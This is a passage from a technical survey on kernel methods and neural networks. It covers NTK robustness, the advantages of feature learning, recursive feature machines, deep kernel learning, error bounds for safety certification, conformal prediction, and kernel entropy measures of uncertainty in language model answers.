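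Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, ask which models become robust once they have as many parameters as the law requires. They measure sensitivity at a test input as the input's length times the length of the model's gradient there. With a sensitivity of 5, a disturbance of 2% of the input's length changes the output by up to about 0.1. The law implies a sensitivity of at least order √(nd/p) for a model with p parameters, trained on n samples of dimension d.

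Random feature models can be far less robust than this limit allows. Bombari and colleagues prove that the sensitivity of these models is at least of order n^(1/6), where n is the number of training samples, regardless of the number of features. Using 64 times as much data therefore doubles the lower bound. NTK regression for a two-layer network can reach the limit up to a logarithmic factor.

The two theorems are hard to compare directly because they cover different activation functions. The result for NTK regression requires an even activation, which takes the same value at t and −t, such as t². The result for random features requires an activation whose average slope under normally distributed inputs is not zero, which rules out even ones. In simulations, NTK regression with the tanh activation levelled off at about ten times its sensitivity with t². Random features with t² kept improving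 as their number grew. I think the activation explains much of the difference that seems, from the theorems, to be due to the type of model.

The positive result also applies only to small data sets. It requires the number of hidden units to be at most proportional to d, so the network can reach nd parameters only if n is not much larger than d. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, the number of training images therefore can't be much larger than 784, but MNIST has 60,000. Sensitivity is a first-order estimate at typical test inputs, so a low value does not certify that the network is robust.

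### Uncertainty estimates from the NTK

Since the trained network gives the same prediction as Gaussian process regression with the NTK, an engineer might use that method's standard deviation s(x) as an error bar. It does not describe how trained networks vary, however. If the initial output is a random function f₀, training to convergence on squared error gives

f(x) = Σ wᵢyᵢ + [f₀(x) − Σ wᵢf₀(xᵢ)],

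where the weights are w = K⁻¹kₙ(x). The sum is the NTK prediction, and the bracket is what differs from one random start to another.

For the infinitely wide ReLU network above, with one noise-free reading of 1 and a test input at right angles to the measured one, the NTK prediction is 0.16. The posterior standard deviation from the NTK is 0.99, but an ensemble of trained networks has a standard deviation of only 0.68. Bombari and colleagues build their network from two halves that cancel at the start of training, so f₀ = 0. Infinitely wide networks of this kind all end at the same function, so the standard deviation of an ensemble of them would be zero everywhere, even far from the data.

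The spread of an ensemble reflects how the weights were initialized and by itself gives no information about the unknown function. To get a guarantee, the engineer again needs a norm bound B, this time in the NTK's RKHS. With B = 2, the interpolation bound permits an error of up to 0.99 × √(4 − 1) ≈ 1.71 at the test input, while a band of 1.96 ensemble standard deviations would extend only 1.33. The engineer must also add an allowance to the bound for the difference between the finite network and the kernel model.

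### Why an exact formula for trained networks is not enough

The kernel changes during ordinary training. Tsilivis and Kempe tracked it in a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and found large changes early in training, with and without adversarial examples in the training data. Such changes can help a network learn features that suit the task, but the theory above does not cover them.

There is an exact kernel formula even so. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, build on a result that Domingos published in 2020. Let Kₜ be the kernel computed from the network's gradients at training time t, and let gᵢ(t) be the derivative of the loss at data point i with respect to the output. For gradient descent with infinitesimal steps,

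final output at x = initial output at x − (1/n) Σ ∫ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) gᵢ(t) dt.

This holds at any width. Guo and colleagues extend it to optimisers used in practice, such as Adam. Their extension applies to the expected output and has an error proportional to the learning rate.

The formula describes a trained network, whose kernel depends on the readings. For example, the final kernel of the 4-unit network from the start of this section is 2.24xx' after fitting y = 1 and 4.47xx' after fitting y = 4. An adversary who changes a reading therefore also changes the kernel, and an integer program that holds the kernel fixed would miss part of the damage. The frequentist error bounds don't apply either, for the same reason they don't apply to a kernel tuned on the same data. The engineer would also have to state B for a space that is unknown until training ends.

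For disturbed inputs, the formula does give a valid inequality. The parameters' movement during training plays the role of the function, and its squared length is at most the total fall in the training loss. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the change from initial to final output differs between x and x' by at most

√(fall in loss) · √(∫ |∇f(x; wₜ) − ∇f(x'; wₜ)|² dt),

where wₜ are the parameters at time t. If the loss falls by 1, the first factor is 1. The second is a kernel distance, but it compares the network's gradients at the two inputs over the whole training run. A certificate needs its largest value over all x' near x. For a Gaussian kernel, that value follows from a one-line formula. Here someone would have to bound the gradients of every intermediate network, which brings back the difficulty of bounding a deep network's slope.

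## Where networks that learn features outperform fixed kernels

When training changes a network's kernel, it also changes the features that the last layer combines. This change, called feature learning, invalidates most of the guarantees described so far, but for some target functions it cuts the data needed from billions of samples to thousands.

### One unknown direction

A single-index model is a function that depends on the input x only through u·x, where u is an unknown unit vector. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over the unit sphere in 100 dimensions, and the target is a cubic polynomial of u·x that has mean square 1 and is uncorrelated with every polynomial of lower degree. As u varies, these targets span a space of 171,600 dimensions.

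A kernel is rotation-symmetric if rotating both inputs together doesn't change its value. The Gaussian kernel, the Matérn kernel and the NTK of a fully connected network are all rotation-symmetric. Such a kernel treats all directions alike, so all 171,600 dimensions share a single eigenvalue. If k(x, x) = 1, the kernel's eigenvalues sum to 1, so the shared eigenvalue is at most 1/171,600. The target's RKHS norm is therefore at least √171,600 ≈ 414, and assuming a norm bound of B = 3 excludes the target.

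The same count limits accuracy. A kernel prediction is a weighted sum of n functions, one for each data point, and none of these functions depends on u. Averaged over all directions u, the best weighted sum captures at most a share n/171,600 of the target's mean square. With 10,000 samples, it therefore misses at least 94% on average, even without noise. This bound holds for every kernel chosen in advance, including those without rotational symmetry.

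A network can change its features during training. Each hidden unit computes σ(w·x + b), and training can turn w towards u. The network then has to learn the 100 coordinates of u and a function of one variable.

The labels y contain information about the direction u on which the target depends. With independent standard normal inputs x, the first gradient step moves a unit's small initial weights roughly along the average of y·x. This average points along u if the target tends to rise with u·x. For the target z³ − 3z with z = u·x, the average is zero, so the first step does not reveal u. But the average of y³·x is 324u, so cubing the labels would reveal it.

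Lee, Oko and colleagues show in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) that gradient descent can produce such transformed labels by using the same data twice. After the first step, w·x contains a multiple of y, so the second step weights each input by a nonlinear function of its label. They prove that a two-layer network can learn any polynomial of one direction from about d samples, up to logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the degree. Rotation-symmetric kernels need about d^q samples for degree q. For a cubic with d = 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, the network needs a thousand samples and the kernels need a billion.

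The theorem assumes Gaussian inputs, layers trained one after the other, and specially chosen polynomial activations. Lee and colleagues also trained an ordinary ReLU network with 1,024 units on z³ − 3z, up to scaling. The network reached a low test error with a number of samples roughly proportional to d when training reused the samples, but it failed to find the direction when training used each sample only once, even with far more data.

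*Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) studies targets that depend on only r directions of a d-dimensional input. If the target is a polynomial of degree p, the network needs about d²r + drᵖ samples. With d = 1,000, r = 2 and p = 5, this is about 2 million, compared with 10¹⁵ for kernels. The theorem requires the target's average matrix of second derivatives to have rank r, which excludes z³ − 3z because its second derivative, 6z, averages to zero.

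### What the separation theorems prove

The input distribution matters as much as the target function. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (2019) proves that when d-dimensional inputs are uniform on a sphere and the number of samples is between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), kernel methods fit at most a polynomial of degree ℓ. Real images are far from uniform on a sphere, and kernels do much better on them than this limit would allow. With 60,000 images of 784 pixels, it would restrict a kernel to linear functions.

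Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, explain the difference with a model in which the target depends on d₀ of the d input directions. Those directions have variance r² and the rest have variance 1. For smooth rotation-symmetric kernels, they prove that the number that matters is the effective dimension

max(d₀, d/r²).

In the limit of large d, kernel ridge regression learns only the part of the target up to degree ℓ when n is between the ℓ-th and (ℓ+1)-th powers of the effective dimension. For example, when d = 1,024, d₀ = 16 and all directions have equal variance, the effective dimension is 1,024 and a cubic needs about a billion samples. If r² = 64 instead, the effective dimension is 16 and about 4,000 samples are enough. The kernel then does as well as one that uses only the 16 relevant directions.

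Their theorem about networks is weaker because it shows only that a two-layer network of a given width can approximate the target equally well for any r, not that training finds the approximation. In their simulations, the trained networks' errors also rose as r fell, though less than the kernel's.

Sparse parities also separate networks that learn features from fixed kernels, and they involve no hidden directions. A sparse parity is the product of k of the d input coordinates, each of which is 1 or −1. For d = 50 and k = 4 there are 230,300 such functions, all uncorrelated with each other under uniform inputs. The argument used for the cubic shows that, after 10,000 samples, any kernel fixed in advance misses at least 95% of the mean square on average over these functions.

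Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, describe how a finite network overcomes this limit. They trained two-layer networks of 512 units on sparse parities with noisy gradient descent. Below a critical number of samples, the weights did not concentrate on the relevant coordinates. Above that number, some units abruptly aligned with the target. Units that started out slightly better aligned received larger updates, which aligned them further. This reduced the remaining error, leaving the other units little to learn from. In their theory, an infinitely wide network with the usual scaling has no such transition and reduces to kernel ridge regression.

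Depth can also separate neural networks from fixed kernels. *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (Ganguli and Constantinescu, 2026) studies a sawtooth on the circle that a network with L layers of two units can represent exactly. Each extra layer doubles the number of peaks, giving 2^(L−1) in total. The best possible method needs a number of samples polynomial in L. The paper estimates that the NTK needs on the order of 4^L samples, which is probably too high. The NTK's eigenvalues on the circle fall like 1/k², and with such eigenvalues kernel ridge regression can fit a wave of frequency k from a number of samples proportional to k, up to a logarithmic factor. That reduces the requirement to order 2^L, which is still exponential. Ganguli and Constantinescu acknowledge that gradient descent usually fails to fit this sawtooth, so the result doesn't show that trained networks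 have the advantage.

All these results assume a particular distribution of inputs. Vitaly Feldman and colleagues therefore asked in 2026 whether learned features could still outperform fixed ones if the learner had to succeed under every distribution. *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (Barzilai, 2026) proves that they can. In the problem it studies, the input consists of m blocks of m² bits. Each block has its own rule, which requires certain bits to be 1 and others to be 0, and the label is positive if at least one block satisfies its rule.

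A two-layer ReLU network learns every such labelling to any chosen error rate below 1/4. Training takes one noisy gradient step on the hidden layer and then ordinary gradient descent on the output layer, with total time exponential in m^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. By contrast, any fixed set of features whose weighted sums reproduce all the labellings needs at least 2^(cm) features, for some constant c > 0.

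This bound also constrains kernels with infinitely many features. Suppose k(x, x) ≤ 1 and, for every labelling, some function of norm at most B has the correct sign and absolute value at least 1 at every input. A random projection could then compress the kernel's features to a number of order B²m³ without changing any label. That number must be at least 2^(cm), so B must grow exponentially with m.

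The theorem settles a question of principle, but we can infer little from it about practical problem sizes. If we set all the unstated constants to 1 and allow 10% errors, the network's time falls below 2ᵐ only when m exceeds a few hundred million. The designer must also know the block boundaries, because the network's wiring follows them. The bound on fixed features applies to representing every label exactly, whereas the network may make some errors.

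Feature learning doesn't overcome every limit of fixed features. Barzilai notes that parities over an unknown subset of the d bits, of any size, also require exponentially many fixed features. Researchers strongly believe that networks trained in the standard way can't learn these parities efficiently either.

### Evidence from real data

Early comparisons on photographs favoured networks. Damian and colleagues cite a test by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues in which the NTK was more than 20 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 than a deep network trained with the best regularisation of the time. That gap reflects both the regularisation and the learned features.

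Other comparisons were closer. Ghorbani and colleagues found that kernels and two-layer networks had similar accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They then added noise to the fine detail of the training and test images, which made the variances of different directions more equal. The kernels' accuracy fell quickly and the network's fell much less, as the theory predicts. A small convolutional network and its NTK were also comparable on the original CIFAR-10 images, but the kernel fell behind when noise replaced the coarse structure. In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) found that the NTK of a wide residual network performed about as well as the network on CIFAR-10 up to about 10,000 training images.

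Karkada and colleagues can predict how a kernel's error falls with more data without building a kernel matrix. Their method works as follows:

1. Compute the covariance matrix of the inputs and rescale each principal direction to variance 1.
2. Write the target as a sum of Hermite polynomials in the rescaled directions. These polynomials are uncorrelated for normally distributed data.
3. Give each polynomial an eigenvalue, using the product of variances described earlier.
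4. Insert the eigenvalues and the target's coefficients into known equations for the test error.

The predictions matched measured errors on CIFAR-5m (a larger relative of CIFAR-10), on house numbers and on ImageNet photographs. The third step also shows why kernels do well on many images. A cubic in a direction with variance 0.01 has an eigenvalue a million times smaller than one in a direction with variance 1, so a kernel does well when the labels depend mainly on high-variance directions. Feature-learning networks learned the polynomials of CIFAR-5m in the same order, so the variance of the data affects them too.

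A comparison from materials science appears to show a much larger gap. *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (Kaplan, Kotliar and Sengupta, 2026) compares predictions of the temperature at which compounds become superconducting. The network's average error was 2.11 kelvins. Kernel regression had an error of 2.24 kelvins with the NTK computed from the trained weights, and 21.7 kelvins with the NTK computed from the initial weights. The similar errors of the network and the trained kernel suggest that the kernel contains most of what the network learned. The initial kernel's error is harder to interpret. The mean temperature was 17.5 kelvins, so predicting zero for every compound would have given a smaller error, which suggests poor scaling or regularisation as well as poor features.

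Kernels have the advantage when the target is smooth. Ganguli and Constantinescu found that the NTK matched or beat a trained network on targets made of a few low frequencies, but on sparse parities the network's test error was ten thousand to a million times smaller than the NTK's.

### A large change in features need not help

A large change in a network's kernel during training does not necessarily mean that the network has learned good features. Göring and colleagues trained networks on true labels and on randomly shuffled ones, from which nothing useful can be learned. On CIFAR-10, the movement of the NTK did not distinguish the two cases.

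On a synthetic target built from products of a few coordinates, the kernel changed more with true labels than with shuffled ones once there were about 3,000 samples. But multiplying the network's output by 100 removed this difference and left the test error largely unchanged. Measures based on the last layer's features also did not distinguish true labels from shuffled ones. An engineer can test whether learned features help by comparing the network's error on new data with that of its initial NTK.

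### Kernels that learn their own features

A kernel method can also find the relevant directions. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) introduced the recursive feature machine (RFM), which rescales the inputs according to their influence on the predictions. In the version that Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *xRFM*, describe, a matrix M transforms every input before the kernel compares it with another. The algorithm starts with the identity matrix and repeats these steps:

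1. Fit kernel ridge regression with the kernel k(Mx, Mx').
2. Compute the gradient of the fitted function at each training input, multiply each gradient by its own transpose and average the resulting matrices. This average is large in directions along which the predictions change a lot.
3. Replace M with this average raised to a power, usually 1/4 or 1/2.

After at most about ten rounds, the user keeps the model with the lowest error on held-out data.

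For a single-index target, every gradient of the true function points along u, so a perfect fit would give a matrix that is zero in all other directions. The first fit only has to be steeper on average along u than along the others. Suppose its average squared slope is 0.36 along u and 0.01 along every other direction. With the power 1/2, M multiplies differences along u by 0.6 and all others by 0.1. In the second round, a difference along u counts six times as much as an equal difference along any other direction.

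Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions*, prove that a related method works. It gives each coordinate a weight instead of learning a full matrix, and it draws fresh data in every round. Consider the target

x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄,

where each of the d coordinates is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The first fit predicts poorly, but its gradients reveal x₁ and x₂. Once these have large weights, the third term becomes easier to detect and reveals x₃, and the last term then reveals x₄. A fixed kernel would need about d⁴ samples to learn the whole function. The reweighted kernel needs fewer than d, for large d. In simulations with 500 coordinates, it also beat fully connected networks.

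The advantage shrinks when the target has no intermediate steps, so that k new coordinates have to be found at once. The reweighted kernel then needs slightly more than d^(k−1/2) samples. For the single term x₁x₂x₃ and d = 200, that is about 570,000, compared with 8 million for a fixed kernel. Zhu and colleagues note that the known theorems give networks an advantage of a factor of about √d in such cases.

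Kernels that learn features were among the best methods for tabular data in August 2025. Beaglehole and colleagues compared xRFM, a successor of the RFM, with 31 other methods, including tuned networks, decision trees and a transformer pretrained for tabular data. xRFM had the lowest overall error on 100 regression data sets and ranked third on 200 classification data sets. It also significantly outperformed kernel ridge regression and the original RFM.

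The original RFM uses a single matrix M for all inputs, which is a weakness when different directions matter in different regions. Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, tested it on clustered data in which each cluster had its own relevant direction. The RFM matched ordinary networks with one or two clusters, but its advantage over a fixed kernel shrank with more clusters because M had to keep the relevant directions of all of them. In the networks, individual units specialised in single clusters. With enough data, the networks beat separate fixed kernels given the true cluster of each input. Abedsoltan and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, a network can succeed with a number of samples polynomial in the number of clusters, while methods with one global matrix need more than any polynomial.

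xRFM addresses this weakness by splitting the data. It fits a model to a sample, finds the direction in which the predictions vary most and divides the data at the median along that direction. It repeats this until each part has at most about 60,000 points, then trains a separate RFM on each part. The parts can therefore have different features, and the training time grows only slightly faster than the number of samples.

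### What learning the kernel costs

An RFM's function space depends on the readings, so the engineer can't state a norm bound B for it before the first trial. The guarantee for the scaling factor β also no longer holds, just as when the length scale is tuned on the same readings.

The learned matrix can also make the error limit far too small where there are no data. Suppose a controller has two settings, and every trial so far kept the second close to zero, where it had little effect. The RFM may then multiply that setting by 0.05. With a Gaussian kernel and ℓ = 1, an untried value four length scales from the nearest trial is then treated as 0.2 away. If we use only that trial, measured without noise, and B = 3, the limit on the error falls from 3 to 0.59. If the second setting has a large effect at that distance, the actual error will exceed the new limit.

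As with a tuned length scale, computing the bound from a fresh batch of trials restores the stated probability over the noise, but the engineer still has to justify B in the new space. Multiplying an input by 0.05 is equivalent to making its length scale 20 times longer, which can take a smooth function out of a Gaussian RKHS or raise its norm under a Matérn kernel. For one input and ν = 1/2, the slope's contribution to the squared norm becomes 20 times larger, so a norm of 3 could grow to as much as about 13. Zhu and colleagues add a small positive number to every weight before rescaling, which keeps the method from dropping an input completely but does not determine B.

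Certificates against perturbed inputs still hold, because the fitted function's norm and kernel are known after training, but distances must be measured after multiplying by M. Certificates against flipped labels don't carry over, because flipping labels changes M.

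## Putting a kernel model on top of a trained network

A recursive feature machine learns features by multiplying its inputs by a matrix. Deep kernel learning uses a neural network for that step. The network ψ turns an input x into a list of features ψ(x), and an ordinary base kernel k compares the features:

k_ψ(x, x') = k(ψ(x), ψ(x')).

The kernel k(ψ(x), ψ(x′)) is valid for any network ψ, because its matrix is the matrix of k at the points ψ(x₁), …, ψ(xₙ). Gaussian process regression works as before, and a prediction with its standard deviation takes one pass through the network. Salakhutdinov and Hinton combined a neural network with a Gaussian process in 2007, and *Deep Kernel Learning* (2015) named the method and introduced a version whose computation grows only linearly with the number of data points.

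### Training the two parts together or in turn

The original method trains the network and the kernel together by maximising the marginal likelihood. Up to a constant, its logarithm is

−½ ln det(K + σ²I) − ½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y.

The first term penalises complexity, and the second measures how well the model fits the readings. Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, prove that if training can also rescale the kernel and the noise, the second term equals −n/2 at the optimum for any network. They conclude that training mostly lowers the determinant, which a flexible network can do by moving all the data points close together in feature space.

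Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, object that the best scale depends on the features and the readings. Features that fit badly need a larger scale, which raises the determinant again. This explains why an ordinary Gaussian kernel doesn't usually end up with an enormous length scale.

The objection is correct, but it doesn't protect a network that can memorise the data. Suppose the network has one feature, which equals yᵢ at every data point, and the base kernel is linear. Then K = yyᵀ, and the fit term never falls below −½. The determinant of K + σ²I is σ²⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾(σ² + |y|²), so the likelihood grows without limit as σ shrinks to zero, even if the readings are pure noise.

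Ober and colleagues saw overfitting in practice too. In a test of estimating age from 23,708 photographs of faces, the network alone had an error of 0.39 on a normalised scale. Freezing the trained network and fitting a Gaussian process to its features lowered the error to 0.23. Training both parts together from that point raised it to 0.34, although the training objective improved. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only three runs and the frozen version's standard error was 0.07. Computing each update from a smaller random batch of data and averaging over many sampled networks each reduced the overfitting.

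Wilson and colleagues reply that the best procedure depends on the application, and they list pretraining and freezing among the options. Freezing also keeps the kernel from changing when new readings arrive, which helps an engineer who needs an error bound.

### Which guarantees survive

Every function in the RKHS of k_ψ has the form f(x) = g(ψ(x)), where g is in the RKHS of the base kernel. The norm of f is the smallest norm of any such g. With good features, a function outside the base kernel's RKHS can therefore have a small norm under k_ψ. For example, exp(−(|x| − 1)²/2) has a kink at zero, so no Gaussian RKHS contains it. With the feature ψ(x) = |x| and a Gaussian base kernel with ℓ = 1, it is the kernel function centered at x = 1, which has norm 1.

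The same feature gives x and −x equal values, so every function in the new space does too. If the true function takes different values at x and −x, it is outside this space and no norm bound B is large enough. The earlier error bounds apply only if the true function is in the space the network produced and has norm at most B there.

As with a tuned length scale, the probabilistic bounds require a fresh batch of readings not used to train the network. Bounds for errors of limited size hold for every permitted set of errors, so they can reuse the training readings, but they still need a valid B.

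Certificates against perturbed inputs need no B. If the network's slope is at most Λ and the base kernel is Gaussian, the fitted model f̂ satisfies

|f̂(x) − f̂(x')| ≤ ‖f̂‖ · Λ|x − x'|/ℓ.

As before, the hard part is bounding Λ for a deep network.

### When different inputs get the same features

Suppose the engineer in the last example measures f(1) = 2 without noise. The features of 1 and −1 are identical, so the model also predicts 2 at −1, with a standard deviation of zero, although nobody has tried that setting. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) call this feature collapse. They trace it to the determinant in the training objective, which rewards features that lie close together. Nothing in that objective keeps the features of unfamiliar inputs away from those of the training data.

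Their remedy is to make the network roughly preserve distances:

L₁|x − x'| ≤ |ψ(x) − ψ(x')| ≤ L₂|x − x'|, with L₁ > 0.

The lower limit prevents collapse, and the upper limit provides the slope bound required for a certificate. If L₁ = 0.5, an untried setting four length scales from the only trial is at least two length scales from it in feature space. For a Gaussian kernel, the noise-free standard deviation at that setting is at least 0.99.

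To achieve this, van Amersfoort and colleagues use residual layers, which add a learned change to their input, and limit the slope of each change. If that slope is at most c < 1, one layer multiplies distances by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c. These limits loosen with depth, so with c = 0.5, ten layers guarantee only a factor between 0.001 and 58. Their software can also underestimate the slopes of larger convolutions, so the constraint is approximate.

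They tested whether models trained on CIFAR-10 were less certain about photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the training classes. The score is the probability that a random house number gets a higher uncertainty than a random CIFAR-10 image. One deep kernel method scored 0.498 without the constraint, no better than guessing, and 0.959 with it. Another method's score rose from 0.876 to 0.958. The constrained and unconstrained models used different network designs, so the constraint may not account for all of the improvement.

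*Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (Jimenez and Katzfuss, 2025) avoids retraining by taking features from an earlier layer. Of the layers where the spread within classes is still more than 20% of the total spread, the method uses the one that best separates the classes. In the paper's tests, this matched or beat methods that retrain the network.

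Either remedy helps a model recognise unfamiliar inputs, but the model can still be wrong about familiar ones. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) cites extensive experiments in which the density of training data in feature space was not enough to show whether a prediction was correct. Preserving distances also conflicts with feature learning, because a network that must reflect every difference between inputs can't fully discard the irrelevant ones.

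### Deep kernels in safety certification

Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, in *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise* (2025), apply error bounds to deep kernels directly. They assume that each reading is wrong by at most ε. If w is the vector of weights that the prediction gives to the readings, their worst-case bound is

|f(x) − m(x)| ≤ s(x)√(B² − c*) + ε Σ |wᵢ|.

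Here c* is the smallest value of (y − v)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹(y − v) over all error vectors v with entries between −ε and ε. It corresponds to ‖f₀‖² in the noise-free bound. If the errors are also independent with mean zero, ε|w|√(2 ln(2/δ)) can replace the last term, and the bound then holds at any one input with probability at least 1 − δ.

The table compares a Gaussian kernel with a deep kernel on simulated systems. It gives averages over 10,000 test inputs, with errors summed over the state variables.

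| System and kernel | Actual error | Worst-case bound | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, two variables, Gaussian | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Linear, two variables, deep | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Car, five variables, Gaussian | 0.51 | 10.33 | 5.60 |
| Car, five variables, deep | 0.06 | 1.48 | 0.46 |

For the car, the deep kernel's 95% bound averages 0.09 per variable, less than half the noise limit of 0.2. Some of the improvement comes from extra data. Both kernels used the same 250 readings for their predictions, but the network had trained on 10,000.

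Reed and colleagues also report that their probabilistic bounds are at least ten times smaller than earlier ones. This overstates the improvement over Abbasi-Yadkori's bound, because they replace its determinant term with one that grows in proportion to the number of readings. With k(x, x) = 1 and σ² = 1.02, the replacement is 97 for 100 readings. The determinant term is 4.6 if all 100 readings are at one setting, and at most 68.3 if they are spread out.

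Reed and colleagues then used deep kernels to certify the safety of a pendulum with an existing controller, using the same kind of barrier argument as Schön and colleagues. With the worst-case bound, the barrier's expected value could rise by 0.077 per step, which certifies a 92.3% probability of staying safe for one step but only 23% for ten. With the 95% bound, the rise was at most 0.000001, and the reported probability of staying safe for ten steps was 99.9%, with 95% confidence.

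The confidence Reed and colleagues state doesn't follow from their theorem. At each input, the noise may break the bound in up to 5% of experiments, and these need not be the same experiments at every input. They take the widest bound in each region of the state space, but this doesn't make it hold at all inputs simultaneously, and the pendulum certificate covers 1,600 regions. Teutsch and colleagues point out this gap, and their grid argument can close it, but the noise term becomes larger. With a hundred million grid points and δ = 0.05, the factor on ε|w| rises from 2.7 to 6.8.

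The norm bound is a more serious problem because it also affects the worst-case bound. Reed and colleagues reuse the Gaussian kernel's B for the deep kernel. They consider this reasonable if the smallest value of the deep kernel over all pairs of inputs is at least as large as that of the Gaussian kernel. The appendix to the extended version of *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise* (2024) describes a check of this condition at 50,000 random points. But feature collapse makes the check easier to pass. If a network gives every input the same features, every kernel value is 1 and the check passes, even though the RKHS contains only constant functions.

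Even the original norm bound B can be invalid, because two of the test systems are linear and a Gaussian RKHS contains no nonzero polynomial, so their norm is infinite. A perfectly trained network doesn't solve this, because if its only feature equals f(x), the base kernel has to represent the identity function, which is also a polynomial. Functions of finite norm can closely approximate these targets, so an engineer could add an allowance for misspecification, but Reed and colleagues don't include one.

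The bounds reportedly contained the true functions in simulation, but the network sizes were chosen by checking when the bounds remained valid, which an engineer who doesn't know the true function can't do. The results show how much tighter the bounds could be with good features, but the safety probabilities are not yet guarantees for a real system.

### Ensembles, Bayesian last layers and conformal prediction

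Other methods estimate a network's uncertainty without a norm bound. An ensemble is several networks trained from different random starts, and the spread of their predictions serves as the uncertainty estimate. A Bayesian last layer puts a normal prior on the output weights, with the features either frozen or trained. Ober and colleagues describe this method as deep kernel learning with a linear kernel.

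Conformal prediction starts from any trained model and a separate calibration set. For a 95% band with 99 calibration points, the user sorts the model's absolute errors on those points and takes the 95th smallest, q. The band is the prediction plus or minus q.

| Method | What it guarantees | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel bound, worst-case errors | Holds at every input, with certainty | Errors within a known limit, norm at most B in the learned space |
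| Kernel bound, random errors | Holds at all inputs at once with probability 1 − δ, if uniform | Known noise limits, norm at most B, features independent of the noise |
| Bayesian last layer | 95% at each input, on average over the prior | True function is a weighted sum of the features, with weights drawn from the prior |
| Ensemble | Nothing | None that yields a general guarantee |
| Conformal prediction | 95% of new readings, on average over inputs and calibration sets | New and calibration data are exchangeable |

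(Exchangeable means that the order of the data carries no information, as with independent draws from one distribution.)

Ensembles require several training runs, and their members can all make the same wrong prediction where there are no training data. The spread of their predictions also depends on how the weights are initialized, as discussed earlier for infinitely wide networks.

A Bayesian last layer can become too certain because it has only finitely many weights. With the two features 1 and x, and 10,000 readings evenly spread between 0 and 1 with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the fitted line at x = 10 is only 0.033. If the true function bends after x = 1, the prediction there can be wrong by any amount. Van Amersfoort and colleagues show the same effect with random Fourier features. In a gap in the training data, the uncertainty was wide after 1,000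 points and almost vanished after a million, although the gap was still empty. A Gaussian base kernel avoids this if the network keeps the features of inputs in the gap apart from those of the training data. *Scalable Gaussian process inference via neural feature maps* (2026) uses a finite set of features, despite this drawback, to make computation faster.

Conformal prediction requires neither a norm bound nor a correct model, so it suits networks whose features nobody can analyse. However, its guarantee is an average over inputs. If 4% of inputs lie near instability, a band that misses every reading there can still contain 96% of readings overall. The guarantee also applies to noisy readings rather than to f(x) itself. Safe exploration breaks the exchangeability assumption, because an optimiser chooses settings with unusually good predictions. Higher confidence also requires more calibration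 data, with at least 999 points needed for a finite 99.9% band.

### Kernels on the answers of language models

Researchers also use kernels to judge whether a large language model is likely to be wrong. They ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the meanings of its answers vary. An earlier method, semantic entropy, sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning, while a kernel measures how similar the answers are to each other.

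Suppose there are n answers and k(y, y) = 1 for every answer y. The eigenvalues λᵢ of K/n are nonnegative and sum to 1, so we can treat them as probabilities and compute

−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ.

This is the von Neumann entropy. Two identical answers give 0, and two unrelated ones give ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If their similarity is 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1 and the entropy is 0.33. Methods differ in how they build the kernel. Kernel Language Entropy, as *SENECA* (2026) describes it, builds a graph of the answers using a model that judges whether one text implies another, then derives the kernel from that graph.

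*A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) instead applies a Gaussian kernel to embeddings, the vectors that a separate network computes from each answer. Its kernel entropy was better than the other methods at predicting whether answers were correct in almost all cases. The tests used OPT models from 2022. The method also needs a good embedding network for the language of the answers.

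Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025) separate uncertainty caused by ambiguous questions from uncertainty caused by missing knowledge in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*. They generate several clarifications of a question and sample answers to each. The average entropy within a clarification measures what the model doesn't know, and the rest of the total entropy measures ambiguity. For example, a question about who has won the most World Series could refer to teams or players. If the model consistently names one team for the first clarification and one player for the second, the entropy within each is zero and all of the uncertainty comes from the question. They report that their method detects ambiguity and predicts correctness better than earlier methods.

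An embedding can rate two answers as similar because of their wording, even when their final results differ. For example, two solutions to an arithmetic problem that differ only in the final number may have a similarity of 0.95, and therefore an entropy of only 0.12. *SAGE* (2026) corrects for this by lowering the similarity of answers with different final results. If it treats the two solutions as completely different, the entropy rises to 0.69. The method uses the corrected entropy as a target when training a model to state its own uncertainty.

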